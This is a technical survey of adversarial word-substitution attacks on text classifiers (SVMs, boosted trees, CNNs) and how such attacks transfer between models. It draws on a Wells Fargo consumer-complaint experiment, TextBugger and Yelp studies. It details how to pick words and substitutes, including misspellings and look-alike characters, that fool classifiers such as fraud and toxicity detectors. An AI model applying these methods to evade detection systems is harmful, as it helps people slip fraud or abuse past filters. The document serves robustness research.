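Changing a word can lower the value only if the word was in the winning window, and then by at most m − r, the winning window's lead over the best untouched one. In the invented complaint, "mortgage" leads "lender" by 0.2, so replacing "mortgage" can lower the score by at most 0.4. A text that repeats its main point in several phrases is well protected against losing any one of them.

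Jacovi and colleagues found that many of the values max pooling retains also have little effect on the label. Max pooling keeps each filter's highest response even when no phrase suits the filter. For each filter, they looked for a threshold above which a response agreed with the network's final label at least 75% of the time, and set all lower responses to zero. This discarded about 44% of the retained values in a network for film reviews, and accuracy rose slightly. An edit to a phrase that supplies only these weak responses is therefore unlikely to change the label.

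*Sequential Learning of Convolutional Features for Effective Text Classification* (2019) casts doubt on the idea that the highest response marks the most useful phrase. Its experiment kept the second-highest, third-highest or a lower response instead, and performance varied with no clear pattern. This is a reason not to treat the phrases with the highest responses as an explanation of the text. An attack still works the same way, because ordinary max pooling passes only the highest response to the final layer.

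Replacing a word can also raise a CNN filter's response. Jacovi and colleagues assembled the highest-scoring phrase for each filter from any words in the vocabulary, including combinations that nobody would write. The best phrases that occurred in real reviews scored 30% lower on average than these assembled phrases. Training does little to shape a filter's response to unnatural combinations, and the researchers suggest that inserting a few could push the response beyond its usual range and cause an error, though they did not test this attack. An odd substitute that an SVM would drop as out-of-vocabulary could therefore add false evidence to a CNN.

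The three families also differ in how they respond when a word is repeated. If a complaint contains "mortgage" three times and the attacker replaces one, an unnormalised linear SVM loses a third of the word's contribution. The trees lose nothing if the word's reduced value stays above their thresholds. The network also loses nothing if one of the remaining two is in a phrase that produces an equally high response.

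### When a synonym acts as a deletion

For a classifier that uses tf-idf, replacing a word with one outside the vocabulary has the same effect as deleting it. In scikit-learn's example, the sentence "Something completely new." becomes a vector of zeros because none of its words occurred in the four training sentences. A linear SVM would score any such text as the constant b, and XGBoost would send it down the missing-value branch at every comparison.

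Replacing a word with another from the vocabulary removes one entry and adds another. If "mortgage" is replaced by a word with a weight of 0.9, the invented SVM's score falls by only 0.3 and the label stays the same. Common synonyms often have similar weights because they appear in complaints with the same label. A rare synonym appears in too few training texts for this to happen, so its weight may be close to zero or reflect an accident of the sample. Tf-idf magnifies the effect of an accidental weight because it gives rare words large entries.

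For boosted trees, a word can be in the vocabulary and still count for nothing. Chen and Guestrin choose each comparison by its gain:

gain = ½ [G_L² / (H_L + λ) + G_R² / (H_R + λ) − G² / (H + λ)] − penalty

G is the sum of the slopes of the error for the texts concerned, H is the sum of its curvatures, and L and R mark the texts on the left and right branches. With squared error, each text's slope is its remaining error with the sign reversed, and its curvature is 1. Suppose 1,000 texts have remaining errors that sum to zero, λ is 1, and the penalty is ignored. A word that occurs in 200 of these texts, each with a remaining error of 0.5, has a gain of about 31. A word that occurs in only two such texts has a gain of 0.17. The trees will almost always test the common word, and if no tree tests the rare one, replacing "mortgage" with it has the same effect as deleting "mortgage".

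Attacks tend to choose rare substitutes. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, compared how often replaced words and their substitutes occurred in the training texts. One attack on a large pretrained network for IMDb film reviews replaced words with an average log frequency of 6.5, or about 665 occurrences. Its substitutes averaged 4.0, or about 55, even excluding those that never occurred in training. They found the same tendency in attacks on CNNs. In one review, an attack changed "smart" and "sweet" in "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" to "impertinent" and "odoriferous". An SVM or a set of trees trained on ordinary reviews might well have learned nothing useful about either substitute.

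Rarity alone does not explain why the attacks succeed against CNNs. Random synonyms from the thesaurus WordNet were also much rarer than the words they replaced, but they lowered a CNN's accuracy on IMDb only from 86.0% to 73.0%. PWWS, an attack that also uses WordNet but picks the most damaging words and synonyms, lowered it to 10.2%.

Mozes and colleagues then replaced only the out-of-vocabulary words with known, related ones, which brought accuracy back to 27.4%. Replacing rare words in general with their most frequent synonyms brought it back to 70.2%, so known but rare words seem to account for much of the loss in accuracy. The comparison is not exact, because the second method also chose its replacements more carefully.

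In a CNN, replacing a word with a synonym that has a nearby embedding shifts the input slightly. The word's contribution to a filter changes by fᵢ · (e_new − e_old), where fᵢ is the filter's weight vector at the word's position and e_old and e_new are the old and new embeddings. The size of this change is at most the length of fᵢ times the distance between the embeddings. Two substitutes at the same distance can have very different effects, because a move at right angles to fᵢ leaves the response unchanged, while a move directly against fᵢ lowers it as far as the distance allows. An attack that uses the network's gradients searches for the harmful direction.

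The source of the substitute words also matters. Singh and colleagues point out that replacing a word with a GloVe neighbour shifts a CNN's input only slightly if the CNN started from GloVe embeddings. Substitutes from general-purpose embeddings harmed all three of their classifiers more than substitutes from an embedding trained on complaints. The complaint-based substitutes are more likely to be words that appeared in the classifiers' training data.

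Training can also turn a small shift into a large one. A network that adjusts its embeddings during training moves only the words that occur in the training texts. "Mortgage" may move far towards other loan words while "hypothec", if it is absent from those texts, keeps its general-purpose embedding. The two words could start close together and end up with responses of 0.9 and 0.2.

### Predicting transfer from gradients

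The angle θ between the directions in which two classifiers' errors rise fastest can help to predict transfer. Demontis and colleagues call its cosine the gradient alignment and calculate it as

R = (∇ℓ̂ · ∇ℓ) / (‖∇ℓ̂‖ ‖∇ℓ‖)

where ∇ℓ̂ and ∇ℓ are the gradients of the source's and the target's error, each a list with one slope per entry. R is also the share of a direct attack's effect that carries over to the target. A value of 1 means that the attack loses nothing in transfer, and 0 means that it has no effect on the target to a first approximation. In tests on digits and Android apps, the researchers found that pairs of classifiers with higher alignment also had more successful transfer.

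For two linear SVMs, R is the cosine between their weight vectors. Suppose another SVM, trained on different complaints, has weights of 0.6, 0.9, −0.2 and −0.1 for the same four words. Its alignment with the SVM in the example is 0.84. This figure applies when the attacker changes all the entries a little, but a word-level attack changes a few entries a lot.

Demontis and colleagues also consider a limit on the total size of the attacker's changes, under which the best attack changes only the entry with the steepest slope. The ratio is then the target's slope for the source's top word divided by the target's steepest slope. From the example SVM to the new one, the attack edits "mortgage", and the ratio is 0.6 / 0.9, or 0.67. In the opposite direction, the attack edits "lender", and the ratio is 0.5 / 1.2, or 0.42. Unlike the cosine, this ratio depends on which classifier is the source.

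Neither formula works directly for boosted trees. Their slope is zero almost everywhere, so calculating R would mean dividing by zero.

Text adds another obstacle, which affects the SVM and the CNN too. Demontis and colleagues assume that the source and target models share the same input features. An SVM's gradient has one slope per vocabulary word, while a CNN's has perhaps 300 for each position in the text, so their dot product is undefined. With the usual text representations, R therefore can't be computed for any pair of the three families.

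*Scalable Whitebox Attacks on Tree-based Models* (2022) gets around the missing slope by replacing the trees with a smoother model and following that model's gradient, but an alignment calculated this way would describe the smoother model as much as the trees. Other attacks don't use gradients. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, search through combinations of leaves, changing the leaf of one tree at a time. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), a study of classifiers for phishing and network intrusion, uses random search guided by the scores of XGBoost and random forests. These methods find inputs that fool the trees but don't give a direction to compare with another classifier's gradient.

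The score differences that Kantchelian and colleagues calculate are more useful for comparison. Their algorithm passes through each tree once and records how the total score would change for every possible change to a single entry. On text, TextFooler does something similar for any classifier by deleting one word at a time, which gives one number per word for all three families. A comparison should use the same procedure for each family, because Lai and colleagues found that lists of important words from different classifiers overlapped more when they came from a common method such as LIME than when they came from each classifier's built-in measure.

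Deleting "mortgage", "lender", "fee" or "bank" lowers the example SVM's score by 1.2, 0.5, −0.3 and −0.2 respectively, the trees' by 1.0, 0.8, 0 and 0, and the network's by 0.4, 0, 0 and 0. The cosine similarity of these losses is 0.93 between the SVM and the trees, 0.89 between the SVM and the network, and 0.78 between the trees and the network. Deleting "mortgage", the best single edit against the SVM, fools the network but not the trees, although the cosines suggest that an attack on the SVM should transfer best to the trees. The network's score falls from 0.3 to −0.1, while the trees' score falls from 1.1 to 0.1 and stays positive. The cosine compares only the pattern of the losses, so predicting transfer for a particular text also requires their size and the target's margin.

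## An experiment on consumer complaints with all three classifiers

Singh and colleagues, in the model-risk group of the US bank Wells Fargo, trained boosted trees, an SVM and a CNN on the same consumer complaints, then attacked all three. The complaints came from a public database run by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator. Each classifier had to name the kind of product a complaint was about. The researchers merged the database's 18 product categories into four classes. They drew 17,000 complaints for training and 2,147 for testing from a copy downloaded in December 2020, and did not correct spelling or remove common words.

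| Class | Training complaints | Test complaints | Share of test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit reporting or collection | 10,298 | 1,307 | 61% |
| Loan | 3,404 | 448 | 21% |
| Card | 1,810 | 220 | 10% |
| Account or service | 1,488 | 172 | 8% |

The boosted trees (XGBoost) and the linear SVM used tf-idf vectors, and the CNN used GloVe embeddings. On unaltered test complaints, the trees and the SVM were right 88% of the time and the CNN 87%. Each classifier correctly classified 93% of the complaints about credit reporting or collection, but only 69% to 73% of those about cards. Always predicting "credit reporting or collection" would be right 61% of the time.

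### Accuracy under each search

The attack replaced a fixed share of the words in each complaint, from 5% to 30%, with close neighbours from the GloVe embedding. *How the CFPB Complaint Database Was Overrun* (McKenna, 2026), a fraud analyst's study of 3.8 million published complaints, gives an average length of 963 characters, or roughly 175 words. The attack would therefore change about 9 words of an average complaint at the lowest setting and about 50 at the highest. Singh and colleagues varied the search step and measured the remaining accuracy, but in these runs they did not check whether the new words preserved the meaning.

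| Classifier | Search | 5% of words | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | Single-word score | 79% | 75% | 73% | 73% |
| Boosted trees | LIME | 80% | 79% | 78% | 76% |
| Boosted trees | Tf-idf | 87% | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| Boosted trees | Random | 87% | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| SVM | Single-word score | 80% | 74% | 65% | 62% |
| SVM | LIME | 84% | 84% | 82% | 82% |
| SVM | Tf-idf | 87% | 87% | 87% | 86% |
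| SVM | Random | 87% | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| CNN | Gradient | 77% | 73% | 72% | 68% |
| CNN | Layer-wise relevance | 80% | 73% | 71% | 72% |
| CNN | LIME | 79% | 77% | 71% | 75% |
| CNN | Tf-idf | 85% | 85% | 83% | 82% |
| CNN | Random | 86% | 86% | 83% | 82% |

At 30% of words, the most damaging search for each classifier leaves the trees at 73%, the CNN at 68% and the SVM at 62%, so the SVM looks the weakest. LIME is the only search querying the classifier that the researchers ran on all three. It leaves the SVM at 82%, the trees at 76% and the CNN at 75%, which makes the SVM look the strongest.

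The ranking of the classifiers also depends on how many words the attacker may change. At 5%, the most damaging searches leave the three classifiers within three points of each other, with the SVM slightly ahead. The SVM doesn't fall clearly behind until 20%. Singh and colleagues describe the CNN as the more vulnerable model overall. The LIME and tf-idf results fit that description at every share of words, but the results for the most damaging searches at 20% and 30% do not.

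The two rankings are not equally reliable. The LIME attack left the SVM at 82% accuracy, but the single-word search lowered it to 62% with the same number of changes, so the LIME result is not evidence that the SVM is robust. Accuracy under any one attack is only an upper limit on accuracy under the worst possible attack. This also applies to the 73% for the trees and the 68% for the CNN, which better attacks might lower further.

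The SVM may rank last because Singh and colleagues had a nearly ideal search for it and weaker ones for the other two classifiers. Scoring words one at a time is close to the best search available against a linear classifier, but against trees it misses the effects of word combinations. The researchers did not try any of the attacks designed for tree ensembles. TextFooler did far more damage to a CNN of similar design, partly because it tests substitute words against the classifier instead of taking a close neighbour.

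A more recent experiment found that the gap between boosted trees and a neural network also changes with the kind of attack. Chiuseni, Bahizire and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection*, trained classifiers to detect fraudulent text messages in English and Swahili. They had a language model rewrite the messages without querying the classifiers, and measured the loss in F1, a score that combines the share of frauds a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Heavy use of look-alike characters and misspellings cut F1 by 99% for XGBoost but only 49% for a network with convolutional and recurrent layers. Translating key phrases into the other language, which is closer to replacing words, cut F1 by 25% and 27% respectively. The test set had only about 71 fraudulent messages, too few for the two-point difference to be meaningful, but the fifty-point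 difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The experiment did not include an SVM.

### Why LIME did so little to the SVM

LIME should work well on a linear classifier. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, worked out what weights LIME assigns to words when it has very many altered copies of a text to learn from. For a linear classifier on tf-idf vectors, the weight of word j comes to approximately

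LIME weight ≈ 1.36 × wⱼ × xⱼ

where wⱼ is the classifier's own weight for the word and xⱼ is the word's entry in the vector. The factor 1.36 is the same for every word, so LIME ranks words by what they contribute to the score. The derivation treats all the altered copies as equally important, but experiments with LIME's default settings matched it closely.

In principle, LIME's ranking is better than that of the single-word search, which did the most damage. If the vectors have length one, a word scored on its own always has an entry of 1, so the single-word search ranks words by weight alone. Suppose one word has a weight of 1.0 and an entry of 0.05 in a complaint, and another has a weight of 0.6 and an entry of 0.20. The first contributes 0.05 to the score and the second contributes 0.12. The single-word search would replace the first word before the second, and LIME would do the reverse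 if its estimates were accurate.

LIME's poor results against the SVM are therefore more likely due to bad estimates than to any strength of the classifier. One possible cause is the length of the complaints. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that LIME's weights stabilize with enough altered copies, but the number their proof requires grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words, so tripling the distinct words multiplies it by almost 20,000. Probably far fewer copies are needed in practice, since the proof shows only that this number is sufficient. Still, their experiments used reviews with about 30 distinct words, and most complaints have more.

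The software's settings may also matter, and Singh and colleagues do not report theirs. By default, the Python package lime generates 5,000 altered copies and returns at most ten words, according to its documentation. Ten words are about 6% of an average complaint, so an attacker who kept the default would run out of ranked words soon after the 5% setting. That would explain why the SVM's accuracy under LIME barely moves, from 84% to 82%, but not why the CNN's fell from 79% to 71% between 5% and 20%. The package also defaults to explaining only the label numbered 1, which in a task with four classes is often not the label the classifier chose.

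The CNN's accuracy under LIME then rose again, from 71% to 75%, when the attack changed 30% of the words instead of 20%. Singh and colleagues suggest that LIME's local surrogate ranks words unreliably below the top few. A more specific possible explanation is that the attack also replaced words that count against the correct label, which helps the classifier. The LIME package can list such words because it sorts by the absolute size of the weights.

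### Other substitutes and checks on meaning

Singh and colleagues next varied the source of the substitute words and the check on meaning. They kept the share of words at 30% and, for each classifier, kept the search method that had been most damaging.

| Substitutes | Check on meaning | Boosted trees | SVM | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | None | 73% | 62% | 68% |
| word2vec, general text | None | 72% | 67% | 68% |
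| word2vec, complaints | None | 76% | 72% | 77% |
| GloVe | Similar embedding | 73% | 62% | 68% |
| GloVe | Same part of speech | 74% | 61% | 64% |
| GloVe | BERT | 68% | 53% | 61% |

The comparison between families depends on the source of the substitutes. With GloVe neighbours, the SVM is 11 points less accurate than the trees. With neighbours from an embedding trained on complaints, the gap is four points, and the CNN becomes the most accurate of the three. Much of the SVM's apparent weakness therefore depended on using substitutes from outside consumer finance, possibly because many of them were missing from its vocabulary and acted as deletions.

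The researchers write that GloVe substitutions harmed the CNN less than general word2vec ones, but their table gives 68% in both cases. They also state at one point that GloVe was the most damaging source for all three classifiers, although word2vec did slightly more harm to the trees.

Adding the language model BERT, which Singh and colleagues list among their checks on meaning, lowered accuracy by a further five points for the trees, nine for the SVM and seven for the CNN. This is the strangest result, because a check that only removed candidates could never make an attack stronger if the attack always used the most damaging substitute on its list.

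The attack without a check chose words that were close in the embedding, regardless of their effect on the score. The researchers had BERT choose among the candidates, so it was not a check in the usual sense. They describe the method as having BERT pick the candidate that is most probable in the sentence, but when discussing the results, they say it finds the most potent attack among the candidates. That would be a different rule and would directly explain the extra damage.

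The more probable word can also change the classifier's prediction more. Suppose the attack reaches "mortgage" in the invented complaint about "a fee to my mortgage", and its neighbours include "mortgages", "refinancing" and "credit". An attack that picks the closest word would substitute "mortgages", which supports the same label. A language model may rank "credit" higher because the word is common and has the right grammatical form. That substitute removes evidence for "loan" and adds evidence for "credit reporting or collection". It also changes what the complaint is about, so the new label may be correct.

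The check for the same part of speech may have had a similar but weaker effect. A plural such as "mortgages" can have a different grammatical tag from the singular, so the attack has to skip it and use a more distant word. The check for a similar embedding made no difference to any of the three classifiers, probably because substitutes chosen for their closeness already passed it.

In *Model Robustness with Text Classification*, an earlier paper from Wells Fargo, Singh, Joshi and colleagues (2020) used BERT to filter substitute words, rejecting any to which it gave a probability below 0.001. Of four candidates to replace "additional" in "additional sound", "extra" passed with a probability of 0.014, while "full", "many" and "total" failed. A filter like this can leave a word with no acceptable substitute, which limits the attack.

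Even a strict filter would not guarantee synonyms. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined lists of 30 candidate replacements for words that an attack had changed in news articles. Lists from a counter-fitted GloVe embedding held on average 0.22 synonyms in the sense the writer meant, or about one synonym for every five lists. Lists that BERT produced by filling in a blank held an average of 0.08 and sometimes included antonyms. The complaint attack used BERT only to choose among embedding neighbours, so these figures do not apply to it directly, but they suggest that its lists also held few true synonyms.

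Chiang and Lee also tested whether a minimum similarity between embeddings can separate good substitutes from bad ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this threshold scored 0.63 at distinguishing synonyms for the right sense of a word from synonyms for a wrong sense. It scored 0.98 at excluding antonyms, but counter-fitting is designed to push antonyms apart, and the ordinary GloVe embedding is not counter-fitted.

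Singh and colleagues do not report having people relabel the altered complaints, so some of the lost accuracy may come from complaints whose correct label had changed. The random search shows that a classifier can still recognise most complaints after 30% of the words have changed. But random changes usually miss the few words that name the product, which an informed search targets, so this result does not rule out changed labels.

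### What the comparison can establish

The experiment tested whether all three classifiers are vulnerable to attack. The researchers tailored each strong attack to its target classifier, and each classifier lost at least 15 points. They did not test complaints altered to fool one classifier on the others, so the results contain no transfer rate. In the 2020 paper, the Wells Fargo researchers had come closer to testing transfer. They took replacement rules found on a CNN, such as changing "good" to "fantastic" before a noun, and applied them to two other neural networks. They did not repeat this with the SVM and the trees.

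The accuracies are also not enough to determine whether the classifiers failed on the same complaints. Under the attack with BERT, the SVM was wrong on 47% of the test set and the CNN on 39%, so the SVM may have shared anywhere from none to all of the CNN's errors.

The random and tf-idf searches are the closest to a common test because only they choose words without using the classifier. At 30% they leave the trees and the SVM at 86% and the CNN at 82%. Tf-idf does no more damage than random selection, although it picks the words with the largest entries in the input vectors of the SVM and the trees. Many of those words are presumably names and other rare words that give little information about the product.

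The random search also serves as the control for random changes. Choosing the words well lowers accuracy more than random replacement does, by 13 points for the trees, 14 for the CNN and 24 for the SVM. By this measure, the CNN depends on particular words about as much as the trees do, and its lower accuracy under attack reflects a greater sensitivity to any change in wording.

That sensitivity may come from the embeddings or from the network, because the CNN differs from the other two classifiers in both. The SVM and the trees both use tf-idf, so the type of text representation cannot explain the 11-point gap between them. The gap could still come from the search, which suits a linear classifier better.

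The CNN also reads at most 256 tokens of a complaint, while a tf-idf vector covers the whole text. The average complaint fits within this limit, but long ones do not. The researchers do not say whether they calculated the 30% of words an attacker may change before or after cutting the text, and this greatly affects the strength of the attack on long complaints. In a 500-word complaint, calculating it before the cut would allow 150 changes. Words beyond the limit have no gradient, so a gradient search would make all 150 changes in the part the network reads, altering 59% of it. Calculating it after the cut would allow only 77 changes.

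The unequal class sizes make the accuracies harder to interpret. The SVM's 62% is almost exactly what it would get by always naming the largest class. Before the attack, it correctly classified about 680 of the 840 complaints in the three smaller classes. The attack reduced its correct answers by about 560 in total, so the whole loss could have been in those classes. With BERT the loss was about 750, so that attack must also have caused errors on some complaints about credit reporting or collection. Singh and colleagues do not report accuracy by class under attack, which would show how the errors were distributed.

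Sampling error is too small to explain the main differences. For an accuracy p measured on n complaints, the 95% margin is approximately

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 2,147 complaints, the margin of error is 2.1 points for the SVM's 62%, 2.0 for the CNN's 68% and 1.9 for the trees' 73%. The margin for a difference between two classifiers depends on how often they fail on the same complaints. For the SVM and the CNN, it would be 2.8 points if their failures were independent and 3.5 if they never failed on the same complaint. The six-point gap between them exceeds both margins. The SVM's six-point lead over the trees under LIME also exceeds the larger of its two margins, 2.7 points. The one-point difference between the trees and the CNN under LIME is too small to be meaningful.

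These margins assume that the test complaints are independent, but some may be copies. McKenna found that letters recurring across several states and dates made up more than a tenth of the longer complaints received in 2020, and Singh and colleagues do not mention removing duplicates. If a tenth of the test set came in identical pairs, the margins would grow by only 5%, but if it came in groups of ten, they would grow by 38%, and the SVM's margin would rise from 2.1 points to 2.8. Groups that large are unlikely in such a small sample of the database. Copies in both the training and the test set could also have raised the accuracy on unaltered complaints.

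The margins also don't include variation between training runs, since the researchers report one classifier of each kind. This matters most for the CNN, whose weights start from random values. The CNN was also small, with 20 filters, far fewer than in Kim's design. A larger network might have been more or less vulnerable to the attacks.

It is also uncertain how far results from one database apply elsewhere, or even to the same database today. The CFPB received more than 150,000 complaints about credit reporting in 2019 and more than five million in 2025, an increase it attributes partly to credit repair firms, social media influencers and AI tools. It now says it cannot rely on the complaints to reflect consumers' actual experiences. A classifier trained on recent complaints would learn from many more form letters and might depend on different words.

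Singh and colleagues conclude that a model's prediction is "only dependent upon a few words in the text". They point out that accuracy drops quickly when the attack changes the most important words, and that changes beyond a certain share have no further effect. Even if a fall in accuracy is a fair measure of this dependence, which is debatable, their figures fit the description well only for the trees. The trees' accuracy fell by 15 points in total, 9 of them when the attack changed the first 5% of words and none between 20% and 30%. The CNN lost 10 of its 19 points in the first 5%, but another 4 between 20% and 30%. The SVM lost only 8 of its 26 points in the first 5%, and 12 more between 10% and 30%, when the attack was changing the eighteenth to the fiftieth most important word of an average complaint.

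## Altered texts passed between linear and neural classifiers

The Wells Fargo researchers attacked each of their classifiers separately, so their results cannot show whether a complaint altered to fool one would also fool another. Other researchers have tried the same altered texts on several classifiers, but most used only neural networks. A few included a linear classifier, usually logistic regression or naive Bayes rather than an SVM, and none included boosted trees.

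### Linear stand-ins for the SVM

Logistic regression, naive Bayes and the linear SVM all score a text with a weighted sum of its features plus a constant, so replacing a word has the same kind of effect on all three. They differ in how training sets the weights.

Naive Bayes sets the weight of each word separately. For favourable and unfavourable reviews, the weight of word t is

wₜ = log [P(t | favourable) / P(t | unfavourable)]

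where each P is the word's share of all the words in reviews with that label. If "delicious" accounts for 4 in every 10,000 words of favourable reviews and 1 in every 10,000 words of unfavourable ones, its weight is log 4, or about 1.39.

Logistic regression and the SVM set all the weights together, by minimising the total error on the training texts plus a penalty on large weights. If y is +1 or −1 according to the correct label and s is the score, the error on one text is

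logistic regression: log(1 + e^(−ys))

SVM: max(0, 1 − ys)

A correctly labelled text with ys = 3 has an error of about 0.05 under logistic regression and exactly zero under the SVM. The SVM's weights therefore depend only on texts near the boundary or on the wrong side of it, while every text has at least a small effect on logistic regression's weights.

Naive Bayes is a less faithful surrogate for the SVM than logistic regression is, because it ignores correlations between words. If "customer" and "service" nearly always occur together in unfavourable reviews, naive Bayes gives each word its full weight, as if they were separate pieces of evidence. With the usual L2 penalty, logistic regression and the SVM split roughly one word's weight between the two words. An attack on naive Bayes may therefore change those two words first, even when the SVM depends more on another word.

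Even logistic regression can differ from an SVM on many inputs. Papernot and colleagues trained logistic regression to imitate an SVM on handwritten digits, using labels they obtained by querying the SVM. The logistic regression model matched 72% to 82% of the SVM's labels, depending on how they chose the queries. Logistic regression and naive Bayes are thus good models of how changing a word affects a linear SVM's score, but less reliable for predicting which texts will fool it.

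### How much transfers between a linear classifier and a CNN

Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TEXTBUGGER*, passed altered texts between logistic regression, Kim's CNN and an LSTM. They used long film reviews from IMDB, single sentences from film reviews, and Wikipedia comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. Their attack ranks words by their influence on the classifier and tries five changes to each, shown here for "foolish": inserting a space ("f oolish"), deleting a letter ("folish"), swapping two letters ("fooilsh"), substituting a similar-looking character or a neighbouring key ("fo0lish"), and replacing the whole word with a close GloVe neighbour ("silly"). The attack keeps whichever change lowers the classifier's confidence most, and stops once the predicted label changes.

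| Source | Target | IMDB reviews | Film-review sentences | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Logistic regression | 95.2% | 92.7% | 92.3% |
| Logistic regression | CNN | 20.3% | 18.3% | 28.6% |
| Logistic regression | LSTM | 14.5% | 28.7% | 32.3% |
| CNN | Logistic regression | 28.9% | 26.5% | 23.7% |
| CNN | CNN | 90.5% | 82.1% | 82.5% |
| CNN | LSTM | 21.2% | 31.1% | 35.6% |
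| LSTM | Logistic regression | 28.8% | 21.4% | 21.5% |
| LSTM | CNN | 23.8% | 24.6% | 26.9% |
| LSTM | LSTM | 86.6% | 88.2% | 94.8% |

Texts altered to fool either logistic regression or the CNN also fooled the other classifier 18% to 29% of the time. Direct attacks on the same two classifiers succeeded 82% to 95% of the time. Random changes to 10% of the words fooled them at most 2.7% of the time, so general sensitivity to damaged text explains little of the transfer.

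Li and colleagues do not state whether they first removed texts that the target classifier already mislabelled. If they did not, the film-review results could be mostly ordinary errors, because logistic regression mislabelled 26.3% of the unaltered sentences, almost the same as the 26.5% in the table for texts made to fool the CNN. The toxic-comment results are less open to this doubt. The CNN mislabelled only 6.5% of the unaltered comments and logistic regression 11.5%, far below the 28.6% and 23.7% in the table for altered comments.

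The paper also gives conflicting success rates for direct attacks on the CNN (82.1% and 85.1%) and the LSTM (88.2% and 80.2%) with film-review sentences. For IMDB, the transfer rates from the other two models to the LSTM are identical to those for an IBM online service, which may be a copying error. Neither problem affects the IMDB or toxic-comment figures for logistic regression and the CNN.

These results are an imperfect guide to synonym attacks because the attack also misspells words. When Li and colleagues attacked online services, whole-word replacement was among the least common of the five changes. If the mix was similar for their own three classifiers, the table mostly covers misspelled words. If a misspelling is out-of-vocabulary, both classifiers lose the original word, so the CNN recognising a synonym could not explain low transfer. The researchers also mention only GloVe embeddings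 as input, so their logistic regression may not have used word counts.

The altered texts kept their meaning for human readers. In a sample of 500, people assigned the original label to 94.9% of the altered texts, compared with 95.5% of the unaltered texts.

*Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues, 2021) tested whole-word replacements on Yelp reviews. Its linear classifier was naive Bayes, which used only the presence or absence of each word. The attack tries every permitted one-word change, keeps the most damaging versions and repeats, replacing about 10% of the words on average. Each change must keep the text's average embedding close to that of the original, using embeddings adjusted to bring synonyms together. It must also leave the text about as probable under a language model. Human raters labelled the altered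 texts about as accurately as the originals.

The researchers measured each classifier's accuracy on the texts made to fool each of the others. The character-level CNN reads letters instead of words.

| Yelp reviews | Naive Bayes | Word-level CNN | LSTM | Character-level CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.01% | 94.18% | 94.70% | 94.88% |
| Random replacements | 86.8% | 94.7% | 94.5% | 93.1% |
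| Altered to fool naive Bayes | 44.50% | 79.90% | 80.76% | 88.03% |
| Altered to fool the word-level CNN | 78.17% | 34.48% | 82.45% | 89.96% |
| Altered to fool the LSTM | 81.12% | 85.17% | 33.19% | 90.99% |
| Altered to fool the character-level CNN | 81.94% | 88.08% | 88.50% | 49.80% |

Dividing the accuracy a classifier loses on another's texts by the accuracy it loses under its own attack gives the share of the damage that carries over. For texts made to fool naive Bayes and tried on the word-level CNN, this is

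(94.18 − 79.90) / (94.18 − 34.48) = 14.28 / 59.70 = 24%

In the reverse direction, the ratio is 9.84 / 43.51, or 23%. Random replacements did not lower the CNN's accuracy and lowered naive Bayes's by only about one point, so the choice of target words and substitutes caused nearly all of this loss.

In Li and colleagues' results, the equivalent ratio (the success rate on the target divided by that of a direct attack) is between 22% and 35% for logistic regression and the CNN. Two quite different attacks thus give similar estimates, with roughly a quarter to a third of the vulnerability to a direct attack carrying over between a linear classifier and a word-level CNN. The TextBugger figures may include some ordinary errors, however.

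### Which direction is stronger

The results differ on whether altered texts transfer better from a linear classifier or from a CNN. On IMDB reviews and film-review sentences, texts made to fool the CNN also fooled logistic regression about eight points more often than the reverse. On toxic comments, texts made to fool logistic regression also fooled the CNN five points more often than the reverse.

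Some of the eight-point gap may not come from shared weaknesses. Logistic regression mislabelled 17.9% of unaltered IMDB reviews and the CNN 10.6%. If Li and colleagues included those errors in their transfer rates, subtracting them leaves about 11 points for transfer to logistic regression and 10 to the CNN. The attack on the CNN also changed more words in film-review sentences (9.8%) than the attack on logistic regression did (6.1%), which gave those texts more chances to fool another classifier.

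On Yelp, naive Bayes, the linear classifier, was about twice as good a source as the CNN when transfer is measured relative to the attack's success on the source. The attack on naive Bayes lowered its accuracy by 43.51 points, and the same texts lowered the CNN's by 14.28, a ratio of 33%. The attack on the CNN lowered its accuracy by 59.70 points and that of naive Bayes by only 9.84, a ratio of 16%. These ratios only approximate transfer rates, because a change in accuracy is a net figure and a text may fool the target without having fooled the source. The results look symmetrical at 24% and 23% only because those figures are relative to the accuracy each target lost when attacked directly.

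Naive Bayes was also the best source of altered texts for attacking every neural network in the Yelp test. Texts made to fool it did 24% of the possible damage to the word-level CNN, compared with 15% for texts made to fool the LSTM and 10% for texts made to fool the character-level CNN. This fits the finding by Demontis and colleagues that simpler classifiers tend to be better sources. The TextBugger results do not, because texts made to fool the CNN fooled the LSTM more often than texts made to fool logistic regression did on all three datasets.

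On handwritten digits, Charles and colleagues found the opposite asymmetry to the one on Yelp. Images altered to fool SVMs transferred less often to neural networks, while images altered to fool the networks misled SVMs much more than random changes did. The IMDB results resemble this pattern, but the toxic comment and Yelp results do not, so the direction found on digits does not reliably predict the direction on text.

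### A small test with an SVM

*Avengers Ensemble! Improving Transferability of Authorship Obfuscation* (Haroon, Zaffar and colleagues, 2021) tests word replacements made against a linear SVM on other classifiers. The classifiers identify which of five people wrote a passage of about 500 words. The attack repeatedly replaces words to produce many versions of the passage, keeping those that lower the SVM's confidence in the true author while staying similar to the original. It continues after the SVM first picks the wrong author, which should help the attack transfer. The correct label stays the same because replacing words doesn't change who wrote the passage.

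They also attacked an ensemble that predicts the author by majority vote among ten linear SVMs, each trained on 30 randomly chosen features. The percentages are the share of altered passages that each target mislabelled.

| Target | Altered to fool one SVM | Altered to fool ten SVMs |
|---|---|---|
| The single linear SVM | 93.7% | 61.0% |
| Logistic regression, same features | 1.6% | 15.8% |
| Naive Bayes, same features | 20.6% | 52.9% |
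| Neural network, same features | 10.1% | 21.9% |
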